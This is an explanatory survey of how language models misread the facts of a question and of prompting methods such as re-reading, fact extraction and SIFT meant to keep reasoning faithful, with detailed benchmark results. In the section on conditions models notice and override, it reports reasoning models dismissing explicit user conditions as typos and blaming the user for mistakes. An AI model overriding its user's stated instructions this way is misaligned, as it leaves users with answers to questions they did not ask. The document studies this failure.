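# Methods for keeping language model reasoning faithful to the facts of the query

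## How reasoning departs from the question

Large language models usually write out their reasoning before answering a problem with several steps. Even when the reasoning is logical, the answer can be wrong because the model dropped or changed a fact in the question. Researchers have proposed many ways to prevent this. Some only reword the prompt or add a checking step, while others retrain the model or fetch documents for it to read.

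In one school word problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that price, and Kylar buys 16. The correct total is $64, for eight glasses at $5 and eight at $3. *SIFT* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows a model-written summary of this problem in which only the 16th glass costs 60% of the regular price. Correct arithmetic based on that summary gives $78, for fifteen glasses at $5 and one at $3.

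### Factual drift and two kinds of faithfulness

Zeng and colleagues call this factual drift, which is reasoning that fails because the model misunderstood the query, not because its logic was bad. The query is everything the user supplies, meaning the question, its stated conditions and any attached text. Drift takes three forms. The model can drop a condition (ignoring Kylar's discount altogether gives a bill of $80), alter one (as in the $78 bill), or invent one, such as a delivery charge that nobody mentioned.

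Two examples come from a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In the first, Carla downloads a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. When the download is 40% complete, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin again. The right answer is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. The model's summary of the question left out the 40%, which is needed to calculate the 40 lost minutes. In the second example, the summary correctly stated that two pairs of heels together cost five dollars less than a pair of boots, but the model then reasoned as if the boots cost five dollars less than the heels. So a correct summary does not guarantee that the model will use the facts correctly.

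Unlike factual drift, which is judged over a whole answer, context faithfulness is judged for each step. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a benchmark of labelled reasoning steps, defines a step as context-faithful if every claim in it either appears in the supplied text or follows validly from it. The two ideas overlap, but a step that draws an invalid inference from correctly read facts fails context faithfulness without being factual drift, and a step can misstate the text in an answer that is still correct.

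Process faithfulness, by contrast, is whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. The $78 calculation contradicts the query but may accurately record what the model computed. Conversely, a model that had memorised $64 during training could print a derivation whose lines all follow from the query, even though none of them helped produce the answer. Comparing written reasoning with the query therefore tests only context faithfulness.

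### The standard techniques

Chain of thought (CoT) is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its final answer, either because the prompt asks for it (classically with "Let's think step by step") or because its developers trained it to reason at length. Models trained this way, such as DeepSeek-R1, are called reasoning models. Self-consistency samples several chains for the same question and takes the most common final answer, which averages out errors that vary between samples. But if most samples misread the discount in the same way, the vote returns $78.

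Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a model to imitate example answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to a question, a rule scores them, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the rule checks only the final answer, it doesn't penalise a misreading that leaves that answer unchanged. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches outside documents and adds them to the context, the text a model can read while it answers. RAG supplies facts missing from a query, but Kylar's query already contains all the facts needed.

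Zeng and colleagues use "post-training" in two senses. When they discuss where reasoning ability comes from, they use it in the usual sense of any training after the first large run on general text, including SFT and reinforcement learning. They also apply it to SIFT, their own method, in which a model lists the query's facts and compares two answers. SIFT doesn't change the model's weights, so here the term means only that the procedure runs on a finished model. Elsewhere in the same paper, they call SIFT "training-free".

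### How often models misread

To measure drift, Zeng and colleagues took two small models' wrong answers on the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and had another model, GLM-4-Plus, sort them by cause. GLM-4-Plus attributed 25.9% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's errors and 34.4% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's to misreading. Zeng and colleagues had earlier reported a Qwen share of over 30%, and they do not explain the difference.

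These are shares of the wrong answers. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, Qwen answered 91.4% of the test set correctly and Llama 74.4%. If both sets of figures come from the same runs, misreading led to wrong answers on roughly 2% of all questions for Qwen and 9% for Llama.

GLM-4-Plus received the question, the standard answer and the model's answer, with instructions to judge like an experienced teacher and output either "read error" or "reason error". That can show that a fair number of failures look like misreading to another model. It can't show much more:

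- Two labels do not separate dropped conditions from altered or invented ones, and they leave no room for "both" or "unclear".
- The judge could not report that the question itself was defective. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-grading physics benchmarks needed a separate category for apparent model errors that came from ambiguous problems, missing assumptions or wrong reference solutions.
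- The prompt describes the model's output as the "Student's Final Answer". If GLM-4-Plus saw only the final number, it had to guess at the reasoning.

Zeng and colleagues report no comparison with human labels, so the percentages are best read as rough.

In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) had people classify Llama-3.3-70B's errors on 583 problems it got wrong in MATH, a harder set that runs from secondary school to early undergraduate level. They found 53 cases where the model ignored a condition in the problem text, 32 where it misinterpreted one and 31 where it introduced one. These categories closely match the three forms of drift and total 116 cases, or at most 20% of the problems, since one problem can have several labels. Another 69 cases involved figures and tables, and it is debatable whether a text-only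 model's trouble with a diagram counts as misreading.

In one example of a dropped condition, a friend has at least 200 eggs, and packing them in groups of either 12 or 13 leaves one over. The model stopped at 157, the smallest number that fits the packing, and ignored the 200-egg minimum. The correct answer is 313, the smallest number that meets both conditions.

### Conditions that models notice and override

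A model can also register a condition and then reason as if it were not there. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with ReasoningTrap, a benchmark of familiar problems with a condition added or changed so that the familiar solution no longer works. One puzzle starts like the textbook rabbit-breeding problem that leads to the Fibonacci sequence, but the pair is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model decided that the rabbits must be temporarily infertile and returned to the Fibonacci solution. Another prompt includes a statement that the puzzle is not a Tower of Hanoi problem, which the model treated as a typo.

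The benchmark has 80 puzzles and 84 mathematics problems. For the mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini proposed five variants of each of 90 problems from AIME, an American competition, and 130 from the hardest level of MATH. A second model and then a human reviewer filtered these 1,100 variants, keeping the 84 that were consistent, solvable and had a different solution from the original.

Jang and colleagues score noticing and obeying separately. A judging model reads the first 15 paragraphs of the reasoning and decides whether the condition is reflected there. The share of attempts that pass is the p-score. The second measure, p-pass@1, is accuracy among those attempts alone:

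$$\text{p-pass@1} = \frac{\sum_k p_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{answer } k \text{ is correct}]}{\sum_k p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is 1 if attempt $k$ registered the condition and 0 if it did not. On the puzzles, four models gave these percentages without and with extended reasoning:

| Model | Noticed the condition | Correct when noticed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2 → 96.3 | 74.3 → 38.3 | 67.7 → 37.2 |
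| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 80.0 → 97.3 | 66.2 → 51.7 | 54.0 → 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1 → 94.1 | 70.1 → 69.4 | 65.9 → 65.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3 → 79.7 | 80.0 → 65.9 | 73.3 → 52.8 |

When Qwen3-32B reasoned at length, it identified the condition more often but followed it about half as often. Gemini's results hardly changed, so long reasoning doesn't necessarily cause this effect.

With extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 72.8% of the original AIME mathematics problems and 29.6% of the altered ones. Cutting its reasoning off after 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) raised accuracy on the altered problems to 51.5% but lowered it on the originals to 28.7%, which makes the cutoff a poor choice for anyone who doesn't know in advance which kind of problem to expect. Telling the model that the problem contained no typos and that it must follow the instructions helped less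 with the altered problems. The best of three wordings brought accuracy to 42.7% on the altered problems and 75.7% on the originals, but another wording lowered accuracy on the originals to 69.9%.

To see where models fall back on habit, Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of reasoning with worked solutions to the original problem and the altered version. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then fell sharply. They also found models giving several alternative interpretations of a plain sentence, blaming the user for a mistake, or attending to only part of the instructions.

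The puzzles rest on only ten ideas, and the judge may count a condition as noticed even if the model mentions it only briefly. Users also make typos, so it is sometimes reasonable for a model to treat a condition as one. Still, the result raises doubts about any method that relies on writing down the facts, because a model that has already noticed a condition and overridden it may well do so again when the condition is on a list.

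### Measurements from 2026

More recent models still rely on learned patterns over the content of the question. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 popular riddles and on altered versions with the trick removed. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the ordinary reading is correct. The models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions, while the 100 human participants averaged 50.5% and 80.5%. Memorization seems to be part of the cause, because the more of a riddle a model could recite from its opening words, the better it did on the original and the worse it did on the altered version. All nine models answered without extended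 reasoning, so the study doesn't show how much it would have helped.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) provides some evidence on this, as it includes tasks where the standard method no longer applies. Turning reasoning on narrowed the gap for every model tested but did not close it, whereas Jang and colleagues had mostly found that reasoning made matters worse. In the clearest case, seven of nine configurations returned the exact wrong result that the researchers had predicted from the usual shortcut. *BrainBench* (2026) includes a milder version of this problem, in which the decisive condition is implied but never stated. For example, walking to a nearby car wash is no use because the car has to be there too. Accuracy on these questions averaged 40%.

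Other studies count misreadings directly, and their figures differ widely. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to check the responses of a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, for misread context. GPT-4o found it in 18.0% of all responses on a 500-problem sample of MATH, 24.5% on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro (a broad knowledge test) and 66.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Only 15.2% of answers on the MATH sample were wrong, so if the labels are right, some responses with misreadings still reached the correct answer. The GPQA figure is doubtful. GPT-4o was given the correct answers and also marked a logical failure in 77.2% of GPQA responses, so it may simply have marked several kinds of error whenever an answer was wrong.

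In some fields, few errors come from misreading the question. For *SAHM* (2026), two annotators with financial backgrounds reviewed GPT-5's errors on Arabic accounting questions. They attributed 70% to mistakes with accounting concepts and 20% to calculation, which leaves about 10% for misread questions, invented facts and unknown terminology combined.

*HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests the strongest set of models, giving seven systems from the summer of 2026 long logic puzzles in Chinese. Misreading a rule or condition made up 11.9% of Grok 4.6's errors, 20.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 26.2% of Claude Opus 5's, with the other four models between 14% and 15.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were also the two most accurate models, and their high shares don't show that they misread more often, because the share also rises when a model makes fewer errors of other kinds.

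The labels again come from a model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and some misreadings probably fall under other categories. Zhang and colleagues label an answer "over-enumeration" if it includes invalid cases because the model did not apply a constraint, which can amount to dropping a condition. That category accounts for a further 11.8% to 27.1% of errors. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on a variant of GRPO, similarly separates misinterpreting the prompt, formalising it wrongly and failing to enforce a constraint. Percentages from studies that define these categories differently can't be compared directly.

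To obtain reference answers for the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues had two models from different companies translate each puzzle into formal logic, and a solver computed the results. An expert then reviewed the translations with the help of an AI agent. In 27.0% of the cases where the two translations had led to the same answer, both needed correcting. Two models can misread a puzzle in the same way, and a method that accepts an answer because two attempts agree will not catch the error.

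## Repeating, rewriting and filtering the question in the prompt

The simplest remedies for factual drift change only the prompt. A user can include the question twice, ask the model to reword it or list the facts it contains, or have a model remove irrelevant text before answering. Most of these methods date from 2023 and 2024, when models were much weaker, so their original results are mainly of historical interest.

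### Repeating the question

When a language model processes a word, it can attend to (draw on) earlier words but not later ones. In Kylar's problem, "every second glass" comes before the number 16 and the question about the total, so the model first processes the discount without access to either. If the prompt contains the whole problem twice, the model can process the discount in the second copy in light of both, because they already appeared in the first.

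*Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) tests a method called RE2, which adds the words "Read the question again:" and a second copy of the question to the prompt. With chain-of-thought prompting, RE2 raised accuracy on GSM8K from 78.8% to 80.6% for GPT-3.5, from 49.7% to 56.7% for Llama-2-70B, and from 92.9% to 93.8% for the newer GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's gains on other tests were also mostly under two points, although its accuracy on questions about working out dates rose from 70.7% to 79.4%. Adding a third or later copy of the question generally made results worse.

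To test the explanation, Xu and colleagues measured Llama-2's attention as it wrote an answer. The share going to the question rose from 0.32 to 0.40 when the prompt repeated the question. Some of that rise may be trivial, because repeating the question doubles the number of question tokens in the prompt.

*EchoPrompt* (Mekala, Razeghi and Singh, 2023) has the model itself repeat the question, to keep it from overlooking conditions, with an instruction such as "Let's repeat the question and also think step by step." In one example, Kelly has five quarters and two dimes and buys a can of pop for 55 cents. Asked how much she has left, a model added up the coins and answered 145 cents, ignoring the purchase. When it restated the question first, it subtracted the 55 cents and correctly answered 90. On GSM8K, the method raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.1% to 82.6%.

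Changing one word of the instruction could determine whether it helped. With code-davinci-002, an older model, the "repeat" instruction lowered GSM8K accuracy from 49.3% to 44.6%, while the same sentence with "reiterate" raised it to 51.1%. Some of the reported gains may therefore come from finding a phrase that happens to suit a particular model.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) ran a larger and more recent test, using plain repetition, in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. They gave seven models available in early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, the whole prompt twice and asked them to answer without reasoning first. Across 70 combinations of model and test, repetition significantly improved results in 47 and significantly worsened them in none. The threshold for significance was loose (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about seven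 significant differences in 70 tests, some of them losses. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the gain did not come from length alone.

Repetition helped most when the prompt gave the material before the question. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests rose more when the options came first. In a task designed to show the effect, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite received a list of 50 names and then had to give the 25th. Repetition raised its accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3%. These results fit the left-to-right explanation well.

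Most of the benefit disappeared when Leviathan and colleagues told the models to think step by step. They found five gains, one loss and 22 ties, and chance alone would produce about three significant differences. They attribute this to step-by-step reasoning often beginning with a restatement of the question. They also observe that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning often pick up this habit, and those that do already write a partial second copy of the question. The experiment is only indirect evidence about models trained this way, though, because it used a step-by-step prompt and not training for long reasoning.

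Repeating the prompt adds little delay unless the prompt is very long, because a model processes its input in parallel and the second copy adds no output. To help, though, the copy probably has to include the facts as well as the question. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated only the question on three question-answering datasets and found no effect.

### Rewording the question and listing its facts

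Repeating an ambiguous question doesn't make it clearer. In *Rephrase and Respond*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 questions such as whether Mother Teresa was born in an even month. She was born in August, the eighth month, but GPT-4 sometimes took "even month" to mean one with an even number of days.

Their prompt tells the model to rephrase and expand the question and then answer it. In a two-step version, one model rewrites the question and another receives both versions. The one-step prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 58.1% to 84.0% on the even-month questions and from 65.0% to 89.8% on average over ten tasks.

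That average probably overstates the benefit of rewording. The baseline was the bare question, with no instruction to reason step by step. One of the largest gains, from 21.4% to 86.8%, was on joining the last letters of four names, a task where writing out intermediate steps helps even without rewording. On CommonsenseQA, whose questions are clearer, accuracy rose only from 84.1% to 85.5%. An instruction to expand a question may also lead the model to add things the user never said.

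Deeply Understanding the Problems (DUP) is aimed more directly at misreading. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving >97% on GSM8K*, use three steps:

1. The model extracts the core question, which for Kylar would be the total price of 16 glasses.
2. It lists the facts needed to answer that question, here the $5 price and the 60% rate for every second glass.
3. It receives the original problem again with both extracts and solves it step by step.

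GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 94.6% to 97.1%. When Zhong and colleagues tried the steps separately on GPT-3.5, listing the facts helped more than extracting the core question, and the full procedure helped most.

DUP also substantially reduced the number of misunderstandings, although most of them remained. In a sample of 300 GSM8K problems, manual labelling of GPT-3.5's errors found 64 misunderstandings with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and 39 with DUP.

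The 64 errors made up 78% of the total, a much higher share than Zeng and colleagues reported. Zhong and colleagues used only three categories (misunderstanding, calculation error and missing step), so an invalid inference from correctly read facts did not clearly fit any of them.

The quality of the extracts matters too. When GPT-3.5 solved the problems, it did better with extracts from GPT-4 than with its own, and worse with extracts from Llama-2-70B. So a weak model that misreads questions is likely to benefit less from its own list of facts.

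### Removing irrelevant text

DUP leaves the original problem in the prompt. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) instead propose having the model rewrite the input without irrelevant or opinionated text and then answer from the rewrite alone.

Rewriting the question is meant to keep irrelevant details from distracting the model. In one problem, Megan has five pieces of candy, and Mary has three times as many and then adds ten. An irrelevant sentence says that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. LLaMA-2-70B-chat put the 1,000 into an equation and answered 328. Given a rewritten question that left out Max, it correctly answered 25.

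GSM-IC is a set of GSM8K problems with an irrelevant sentence added. When that sentence was on the same topic as the problem, the method raised the model's accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently help. On trivia questions where the user suggested or rejected an answer, the method raised accuracy from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% the model achieved without the user's opinion.

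Restating the question can reduce the effect of a distraction without deleting it. On a larger GSM-IC set, EchoPrompt raised code-davinci-002's accuracy from 46.7% to 52.8%, even though the model copied the irrelevant sentences into its restatement.

Filtering seems especially risky for altered puzzles like those in ReasoningTrap. A model that takes a puzzle to be the Tower of Hanoi could easily dismiss the statement that it isn't as irrelevant and delete it. The second step would then be unable to recover that condition. Weston and Sukhbaatar acknowledge more generally that removed text may have been important.

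### Results on reasoning models

*Focused Chain-of-Thought* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on models trained to reason at length. One model extracts the facts into a numbered list and adds the question after it. A reasoning model then receives only this extract, with instructions to reason step by step and cite the numbered facts it uses. The extract can come from the same model or a larger one.

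The method is mainly meant to shorten the reasoning, and it does. With extracts from GPT-5 mini, the reasoning model Qwen3-14B used 2,437 tokens per problem on a 500-problem sample of MATH, down from 4,931 with the ordinary prompt. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 98.6%. These scores count a problem as solved if any of five attempts is correct, which could hide many misreadings.

Struppek and colleagues also tested two older prompts that keep the original question and ask the model to identify its conditions or variables before solving it, much as DUP does. Neither noticeably changed accuracy or length. Asking for a list of all known conditions raised GSM-Hard scores by 0.5 to 1.6 points at all four model sizes, but on the MATH sample it raised some scores and lowered others. Asking reasoning models to list the facts first therefore seems to add little on ordinary mathematics problems.

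The extracts helped most on GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K with unusual ones. They raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 71.9% to 77.0%. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with 4,933,828 and sells the rest at $2 each. Given the original question, the model treated the large number as a typo and answered $16.13. Given the extract, it still noted a possible typo but used only the stated facts, as instructed, and answered −$9,867,630.

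The benchmark counts the negative figure as correct, and the model did stop overriding a stated condition, a tendency Jang and colleagues found in reasoning models. Struppek and colleagues think telling the model to take the numbers as given might work equally well without an extract. The new answer also may not be better, since a person would probably point out that the question makes no sense.

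*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) found a similar failure in the five models it tested. When a word problem was nonsensical, the models often calculated with the given information without checking whether the problem made sense. An instruction to use only the stated facts could reinforce that tendency. The models did exceptionally well on standard word problems, which leaves little room for prompting methods to improve results there.

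### Conditions lost in the rewrite

A rewrite or extract can drop, alter or invent a condition. None of these methods checks for this, though the two-step version of Rephrase and Respond includes an instruction to "maintain all information in the original question". Struppek and colleagues found extracts that omitted an instruction to give the answer as a percentage, so the reasoning model answered 0.05 instead of 5%.

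Small changes to the question appear even in the examples used to present these methods. One extraction prompt for Focused Chain-of-Thought includes a sample problem in which a photo has 20,000 likes after one week and 70 times as many "three weeks later", which is the end of the fourth week. The sample extract labels the second figure "after 3 weeks". In an example of System 2 Attention, the original question asks which American actor performs with a band, but the rewritten one asks only who performs with it, although the accompanying context keeps the original wording. Neither change affects the answer, but similar changes could matter in another problem.

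A program can check an extract's format, but a correct format is weak evidence that the content is good. Qwen3-14B scored 97.2% on the MATH sample when working from its own extracts and 92.8% when working from those of the smaller Qwen3-4B, although 99.8% of the extracts were correctly formatted in both cases. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 86.7% to 60.0% when it worked from its own extracts.

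An obvious safeguard is to give the model the original question along with the rewrite. Three of the papers tested this, with the following accuracy in percent:

| Method and test | Original only | Rewrite only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoPrompt, code-davinci-002 on GSM8K (Mekala and colleagues) | 61.1 | 62.1 | 65.9 |
| Focused Chain-of-Thought, Qwen3-14B on MATH (Struppek and colleagues) | 99.4 | 98.6 | 99.2 |
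| System 2 Attention, LLaMA-2-70B-chat on trivia with user opinions (Weston and Sukhbaatar) | 62.8 | 80.3 | 74.5 |

In the EchoPrompt row, the model rewrote the query in compound sentences. Other kinds of rewrite reduced accuracy more. When the model moved the question to the front of the query and answered from that version alone, accuracy fell to 55.1%, below the score for the original query.

For the first two methods, keeping the original query was better than using the rewrite alone, though the difference for Focused Chain-of-Thought is only three problems out of 500. System 2 Attention did worse when the prompt included both versions, because the original brought back the opinions that the rewrite had removed. Keeping the original therefore makes sense when the main risk is that the rewrite will drop a condition, but less so when the query contains misleading text. A user often won't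 know in advance which is the case.

Even when the prompt includes both the original question and the extract, the model may not detect differences between them. In the Focused Chain-of-Thought test, the model was instructed to consult the original only if something in the extract was unclear or ambiguous. But an extract can omit a condition and still seem clear, as a list for Kylar's problem would if it left out the discount. Catching that error requires a deliberate comparison with the query, which SIFT attempts by checking whether the answer from its list alone matches the answer from the list and the query together.

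## SIFT: writing out the facts and comparing two answers

In SIFT, short for Stick to the Facts, the model answers once from its list of facts alone and once from the query and the list together. SIFT accepts the answer if the two match. If they differ, the model may have misread something, so it revises the list and tries again.

Zeng and colleagues call the list a Sticker, after the sticky notes people use to keep track of important details. It contains the query's conditions on separate numbered lines, followed by the core question in one sentence.

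### The procedure

One model does all the work, following a different prompt for each operation:

1. **Sticker Generation.** The model reads the query and writes a Sticker.
2. **Consensus Prediction.** The model answers from the Sticker alone and then from the query with the Sticker below it. If the two answers are equivalent, SIFT returns the second and stops.
3. **Forward Optimization.** If they differ, the model compares the Sticker with the query and fixes missing, incorrect or redundant conditions and any imprecise wording of the question. Consensus Prediction then runs again with the corrected Sticker.
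4. **Inverse Generation.** If the answers still differ, the model takes its latest solution from the query and Sticker and works backwards to a Sticker that could have led to it. Forward Optimization corrects this new Sticker against the query, and Consensus Prediction runs a third time.
5. **Fallback.** If the third pair of answers also differs, the model answers the query directly, without a Sticker.

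The three Stickers can be written as

$$S_1 = \mathrm{SG}(Q), \qquad S_2 = \mathrm{FO}(Q, S_1), \qquad S_3 = \mathrm{FO}(Q, \mathrm{IG}(P_{Q,S_2}))$$

where $Q$ is the query, SG, FO and IG are the operations in steps 1, 3 and 4, and $P_{Q,S_2}$ is the model's solution from the query and the second Sticker.

In the abstract of the paper's first version, Zeng and colleagues describe the two answers differently, with one based on the query alone and the other on the query and the Sticker. But in both versions of the paper, the algorithm compares an answer based on the Sticker alone with one based on the query and the Sticker, and the final abstract matches this. The difference matters because a model that sees the query in both attempts could fill in a condition missing from the Sticker each time, and the omission would go unnoticed.

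In the problem about Kylar's glasses, the model used Forward Optimization to correct its first Sticker against the query. It changed "the 16th glass" to "every second glass" and added the number of glasses Kylar wants to buy.

Inverse Generation is meant to improve the wording of a Sticker, not its content. Models can give different answers to two texts that mean the same thing, so Zeng and colleagues try to phrase the conditions as the model would. In their example, a train travels 75 miles to a second city and 100 miles to a third, and the distance back to the first city is 50 miles less than those two legs combined. The original Sticker was correct but included the phrase "It goes 100 miles from the second city to the third city". The final version uses "the distance from the second city to the third city", which is closer to the model's wording in its own solution.

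However, working backwards from a solution can lose information. In the same example, the Sticker that Inverse Generation produced described this distance only as "known", without the number, and Forward Optimization then restored the 100 miles. The final Sticker also lists the sum 75 + 100 = 175 as a condition, although the query doesn't contain it and the prompt for Inverse Generation includes an instruction to leave out reasoning. If the model got such a sum wrong, the error would enter the Sticker as a given fact.

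### A dropped condition and a copied ambiguity

Carla's download, which takes 160 minutes in all, shows how the comparison can catch an omission. The Sticker left out the 40%, so a model given only the Sticker can't work out how much time she lost. It might ignore the first attempt and answer 20 + 100 = 120. (The 120 is only an illustration, as Zeng and colleagues show the faulty Sticker but not the answer it produced.) With the query also in the prompt, the model could use the 40% and answer 160. Because the answers differ, SIFT moves on to Forward Optimization, where the model should add the missing condition to the Sticker. Both answers should then be 160.

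This works only if the model uses the query in its second attempt. If it relied on the Sticker again, it would answer 120 both times, and SIFT would accept the wrong total.

Agreement between the two answers isn't strictly necessary for correctness, although Zeng and colleagues call it a necessary "(though not sufficient)" condition in the first version of the paper. In the Carla example, the second answer is already correct when the two disagree.

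A Sticker can also be faithful to the query and still not help. In another GSM8K problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which "increased the value of the house by 150%". The task is to find his profit, but it is unclear what the 150% is a percentage of. If it is the purchase price, the house gains $120,000 in value and he makes $70,000, the benchmark's reference answer. If it is the cost of the repairs, the house gains $75,000 and he makes $25,000.

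The Sticker for this problem lists the condition as "The value of the house increases by 150%." The wording keeps the ambiguity and drops the word "This", which links the increase to the repairs in the query. A model that settles on one reading will probably apply it in both attempts, so agreement between them would not show that it had understood Josh's situation. SIFT has no step for asking the user what they meant.

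DeepSeek-R1 noticed the problem when it reasoned about Josh at length. It reread the sentence, considered both the original value and the repair cost, and distinguished "increased by" from "increased to". Zeng and colleagues call this self-verification and regard it as a random safeguard, because a reasoning model may not do it on a given problem, whereas SIFT makes the comparison every time.

### Results by stage

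Zeng and colleagues report accuracy after each of three stages. Stage 1 is Sticker Generation and Consensus Prediction, Stage 2 adds Forward Optimization, and Stage 3 is the full procedure. If the two answers still differed at the end of a stage, they used the model's direct answer to the query. The scores below are percentages, and the baseline is ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. GPQA-Diamond is the hardest subset of GPQA, and AIME 2024 and 2025 are the same competition in different years.

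| Model and test | Baseline | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 78.33 | 84.67 | 85.33 | 85.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 69.80 | 74.00 | 76.00 | 77.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MATH-500 | 97.30 | 97.93 | 98.07 | 98.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 38.20 | 43.60 | 45.20 | 47.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 74.37 | 77.56 | 78.62 | 79.23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPQA-Diamond | 24.24 | 25.25 | 25.76 | 26.26 |
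| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 44.60 | 47.80 | 49.80 | 51.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 84.15 | 86.13 | 87.87 | 88.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 69.60 | 70.40 | 70.80 | 71.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 91.43 | 92.57 | 92.95 | 92.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA-Diamond | 33.83 | 32.83 | 33.33 | 35.86 |

The full procedure beat the baseline in all 11 cases. The strongest evidence comes from the two Llama models on MATH-500 and GSM8K. Llama-3.2-3B solved 44 more of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and about 64 more of the 1,319 in GSM8K, gains too large to be due to chance.

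The GPQA-Diamond results are much weaker. The test has 198 questions with four options each, so the final gains for Llama and Qwen are only four questions each. Llama's scores are also close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen got two fewer questions right after Stage 1 than without SIFT, and did better than without SIFT only in Stage 3.

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so DeepSeek-R1's gain of 7.34 points is about two problems. Zeng and colleagues averaged ten runs, which reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers but doesn't add any problems. Most of the gain came in Stage 1, before the model had revised any Stickers, when correct answers over those 300 attempts rose from 235 to 254. Forward Optimization and Inverse Generation together added three more, bringing the total to 257 by the end of Stage 3.

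The revisions contributed more on AIME 2025, but the 69.80% baseline may not be comparable. Unlike the three SIFT scores, it does not correspond to a whole number of correct answers in ten runs of 30 problems, so it probably comes from a different number of runs or from another source.

### Why Stage 1 does most of the work

With the direct answer as a fallback, Stage 1 is equivalent to a majority vote among three answers: one from the Sticker, one from the query and Sticker, and one from the query alone (the direct answer). If the first two agree, they form a majority. If they differ, Stage 1 uses the direct answer, whether it matches one of them and forms a majority or all three differ.

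Some of the improvement may therefore come from voting rather than from writing out the facts. Voting also helps with ordinary prompts, as in self-consistency. This is a particular concern for DeepSeek-R1, because its answers varied from run to run. The other models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, but Zeng and colleagues could not change the sampling settings of the service they used for R1. They compare R1's accuracy with SIFT to its accuracy with a single ordinary answer, but don't report a vote among three ordinary answers, which would have been a fairer baseline.

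Another of their experiments turns out to test less than it seems to. Zeng and colleagues tried three rules for Stage 1, using Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K:

| Compare these two answers | If they differ, use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker alone; query and Sticker | query alone | 77.56% |
| Sticker alone; query alone | query and Sticker | 77.02% |
| query alone; query and Sticker | Sticker alone | 76.04% |

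They conclude that the first rule, SIFT's own, is the best. But all three rules take the same majority vote and give different results only when all three answers differ. The experiment shows that the direct answer is the best choice in those cases and the Sticker-only answer the worst. It doesn't show that comparing the answer from the Sticker alone with the answer from the query and Sticker is a better test for misreading than comparing another pair of answers.

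Some evidence also supports SIFT. Zeng and colleagues measured the share of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong GSM8K answers in which the first error was a misreading. This share fell from 25.93% with ordinary prompting to 15.30% after Stage 1, 15.09% after Stage 2 and 14.73% after Stage 3. If these shares apply to the runs in the results table, misreadings fell from about 29 problems to 15 in Stage 1, while other errors barely changed, from 84 to 83. This pattern is consistent with the Sticker helping the model read the query. However, the numbers are small, and the labels have the same weaknesses as the error statistics for factual drift. A vote among three ordinary answers might also remove some misreadings, so the missing baseline matters here too.

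The later stages made the two answers agree more often, but had less effect on accuracy. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, the share of problems where both answers were correct rose by 6.14 points in Stage 2 and another 4.85 in Stage 3, while overall accuracy rose by only 1.67 points across both stages. On most of the problems where both answers became correct, the direct answer seems to have been correct already, and the revisions just made the fallback unnecessary.

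Zeng and colleagues also repeated the revision steps several times with the same model and test. Repeating Forward Optimization soon stopped helping, but adding Inverse Generation raised accuracy somewhat further. The first repeat of each step brought the largest gain. The researchers suggest that a good Sticker is fairly easy to write for GSM8K and that harder problems might need more rounds.

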